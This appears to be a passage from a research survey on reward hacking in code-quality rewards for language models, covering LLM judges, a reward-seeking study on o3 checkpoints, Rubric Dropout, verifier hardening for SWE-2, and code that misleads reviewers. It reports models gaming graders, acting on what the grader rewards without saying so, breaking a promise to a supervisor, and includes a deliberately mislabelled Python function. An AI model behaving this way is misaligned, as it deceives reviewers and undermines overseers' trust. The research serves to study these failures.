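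The improvement is modest, and even the full method wrongly gave credit 18% of the time when responses were designed to deceive it. The rate was 21.4% for criteria with a program check and 13.7% for those left to the judge. The 21.4% rate shows that a program check offers limited protection when a language model has to read the response first. The comparison doesn't show that judges are safer, because the two sets of criteria differ.

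Code has an advantage here because an analyser can check directly whether every function has a caller, and comments in the program don't affect the result. The judge can then assess things like whether names fit their purpose. The three policies that Yu and colleagues trained averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on the 15 benchmarks than policies rewarded only for final answers. However, the tasks were questions about images and the method changed several things at once, so these gains can't be credited to the program checks alone.

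Tools can also be exploited, because they check only part of what makes code good and a policy may sacrifice the rest. Kadam found that revising code in response to an analyser's complaints reduced the number of complaints, but a judge gave the revised code lower scores for every model. A tool can't be persuaded as a judge can, so combining the two makes both kinds of exploitation harder.

### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

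A policy usually needs many groups to learn that a judge gives commented code higher scores. A model that can reason about its grader may infer this much sooner. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit without thinking about any grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

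This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because a model that wants to please its users and one that wants to please its grader act identically when both want the same thing. The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed. They wrote articles, papers and other documents according to which the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. The measure was

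grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share of comprehensions in the second

A positive gap means the model followed the grader's preference over the users'. If the documents had only drawn attention to comprehensions, both copies would have used more of them and the gap would have been about zero.

The researchers applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They tested three features of coding style: comprehensions, double quotation marks and defensive checks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers rose during training, though more strongly in some evaluations than in others. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the model's behaviour changed much less.

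The effect went beyond style. In one evaluation, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish the task without it. The documents for one copy of the model described a grader that rewards finishing the task, while the documents for the other described a grader that rewards honesty. In each case, the company's leadership preferred the opposite.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
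|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the larger change came from the model believing that the grader rewards honesty. o3 is now an old model, and companies don't release models at this stage of training. The results therefore show a tendency that reinforcement learning can create and that later safety training may weaken.

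The style tests did not measure code quality, since neither loops nor comprehensions are better in general, but they suggest a problem for quality rubrics. If a model believes that graders want defensive checks everywhere, it may write them even for a project whose maintainers have asked it not to. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an illustration, a model made its code worse for any human reader by adding an unrelated text-processing pattern because a grading file in its workspace checked for it.

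A quality reward might also teach a model to write clear code only when it expects a grader. In the researchers' tests, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted on what the grader would reward in 39% to 42%, so reading a model's reasoning would miss some cases. Developers could check for this behavior by comparing code written in obvious tests with code written in ordinary use.

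### Changing the grader during training

If a policy adapts to its grader, the developer can keep changing the grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of the rubric's criteria at every training step, so a policy that has learned a standard formula for satisfying the full rubric gets a less predictable reward. This should help against tricks that exploit particular criteria. It does not help if the judge favours commented code on every criterion, because commented code still scores higher whichever criteria are left out.

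To measure hacking, the researchers had the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family separately grade the policy's answers every 20 steps. They treated a divergence between the two judges' scores as a sign of hacking. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors may change along with the policy, which happened in Liu and colleagues' work.

Another approach is to repair the grader whenever a policy finds a flaw in it. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), on the coding model of the same name, describes a data pipeline that hardens tasks against reward hacking. While training the model's successor, SWE-2, Cognition repeatedly used earlier checkpoints of SWE-2 to harden its verifiers, which decide whether an attempt succeeded. This makes sense because later checkpoints are likely to try exploits that earlier ones found, and a model in training searches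 for exploits more persistently than a rubric's author does.

The weak point of the hardening is recognising exploits. A failed test or an edited test file is easy to identify, but someone still has to notice when a readable-looking program deserves a lower score. If another judge does this, an exploit that fools both judges will survive every round. SWE-2's better benchmark scores don't show how well the hardening worked, because Cognition also tripled the number of training environments and changed the training algorithm.

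SWE-2's reward has a feature that limits small biases. An attempt gets 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a penalty for its cost:

reward = success − weight × cost

If one of the verifiers is a judge, a slight preference for comments affects the reward only when it turns a failure into a success. Longer answers also incur a larger cost penalty, which discourages padding. However, the reward gives no credit for improving code that already succeeds, and rewarding such improvements is the main purpose of a graded quality score. When every attempt in a group succeeds, their rewards can differ only through the cost penalty.

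A rubric that changes during training also needs to be checked against an outside reference, such as the experts' passages in Meta's work on prose or, for code, maintainers' accepted clean-ups. This would show when a revised rubric had started to score the policy's habits higher than those of the project's maintainers.

### Code that looks clear but misleads a reviewer

The exploits that people have caught so far were mostly obvious to anyone who read the output. A subtler outcome would be code that looks clear to both the judge and a human reviewer but hides a fault. Here is another version of the exam-marks function:

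```python
def average_passing_mark(marks, pass_mark):
    """Return the average of all marks at or above the pass mark."""
    passing = [mark for mark in marks if mark > pass_mark]
    if not passing:
        return 0
    return sum(passing) / len(passing)
```

According to its description, the function includes marks equal to the pass mark, but the code leaves them out. It still returns 70 for the marks 40, 60 and 80 with a pass mark of 50, so tests without a borderline mark won't reveal the fault. A reviewer who trusts the description and the tidy layout may approve it.

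Training could increase the share of remaining faults that the judge misses. Suppose that 20 of every 100 programs that pass their tests have a fault, 10 of them easy to spot and 10 hidden by reassuring names and comments. The judge marks down only the easy ones, and training replaces those programs with correct ones. Only 10 faults remain, but a reviewer who relies on the same cues as the judge now catches none of them, where before they caught half. If the model instead learns to hide the easy faults too, all 20 remain and the reviewer misses them all.

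Clear code can also help reviewers, because it makes many faults easier to find. A reviewer who compares the description with the third line of this function can see the mistake immediately, but would have more trouble finding it in the tangled version with its flags and counters. Whether a quality reward helps or harms reviewers therefore depends on whether the policy learns to write code that is easier to check or code that only looks easier to check.

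Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model with a flawed grader will pursue what looks correct over what is correct, but their experiments didn't include human reviewers. None of the training experiments described here measured whether people miss more faults in code from a policy trained on a judge's scores. Robeyns and Aitchison's comparison comes closest, but their annotators only chose the better of two programs, and nobody recorded whether they overlooked faults in the one they chose.
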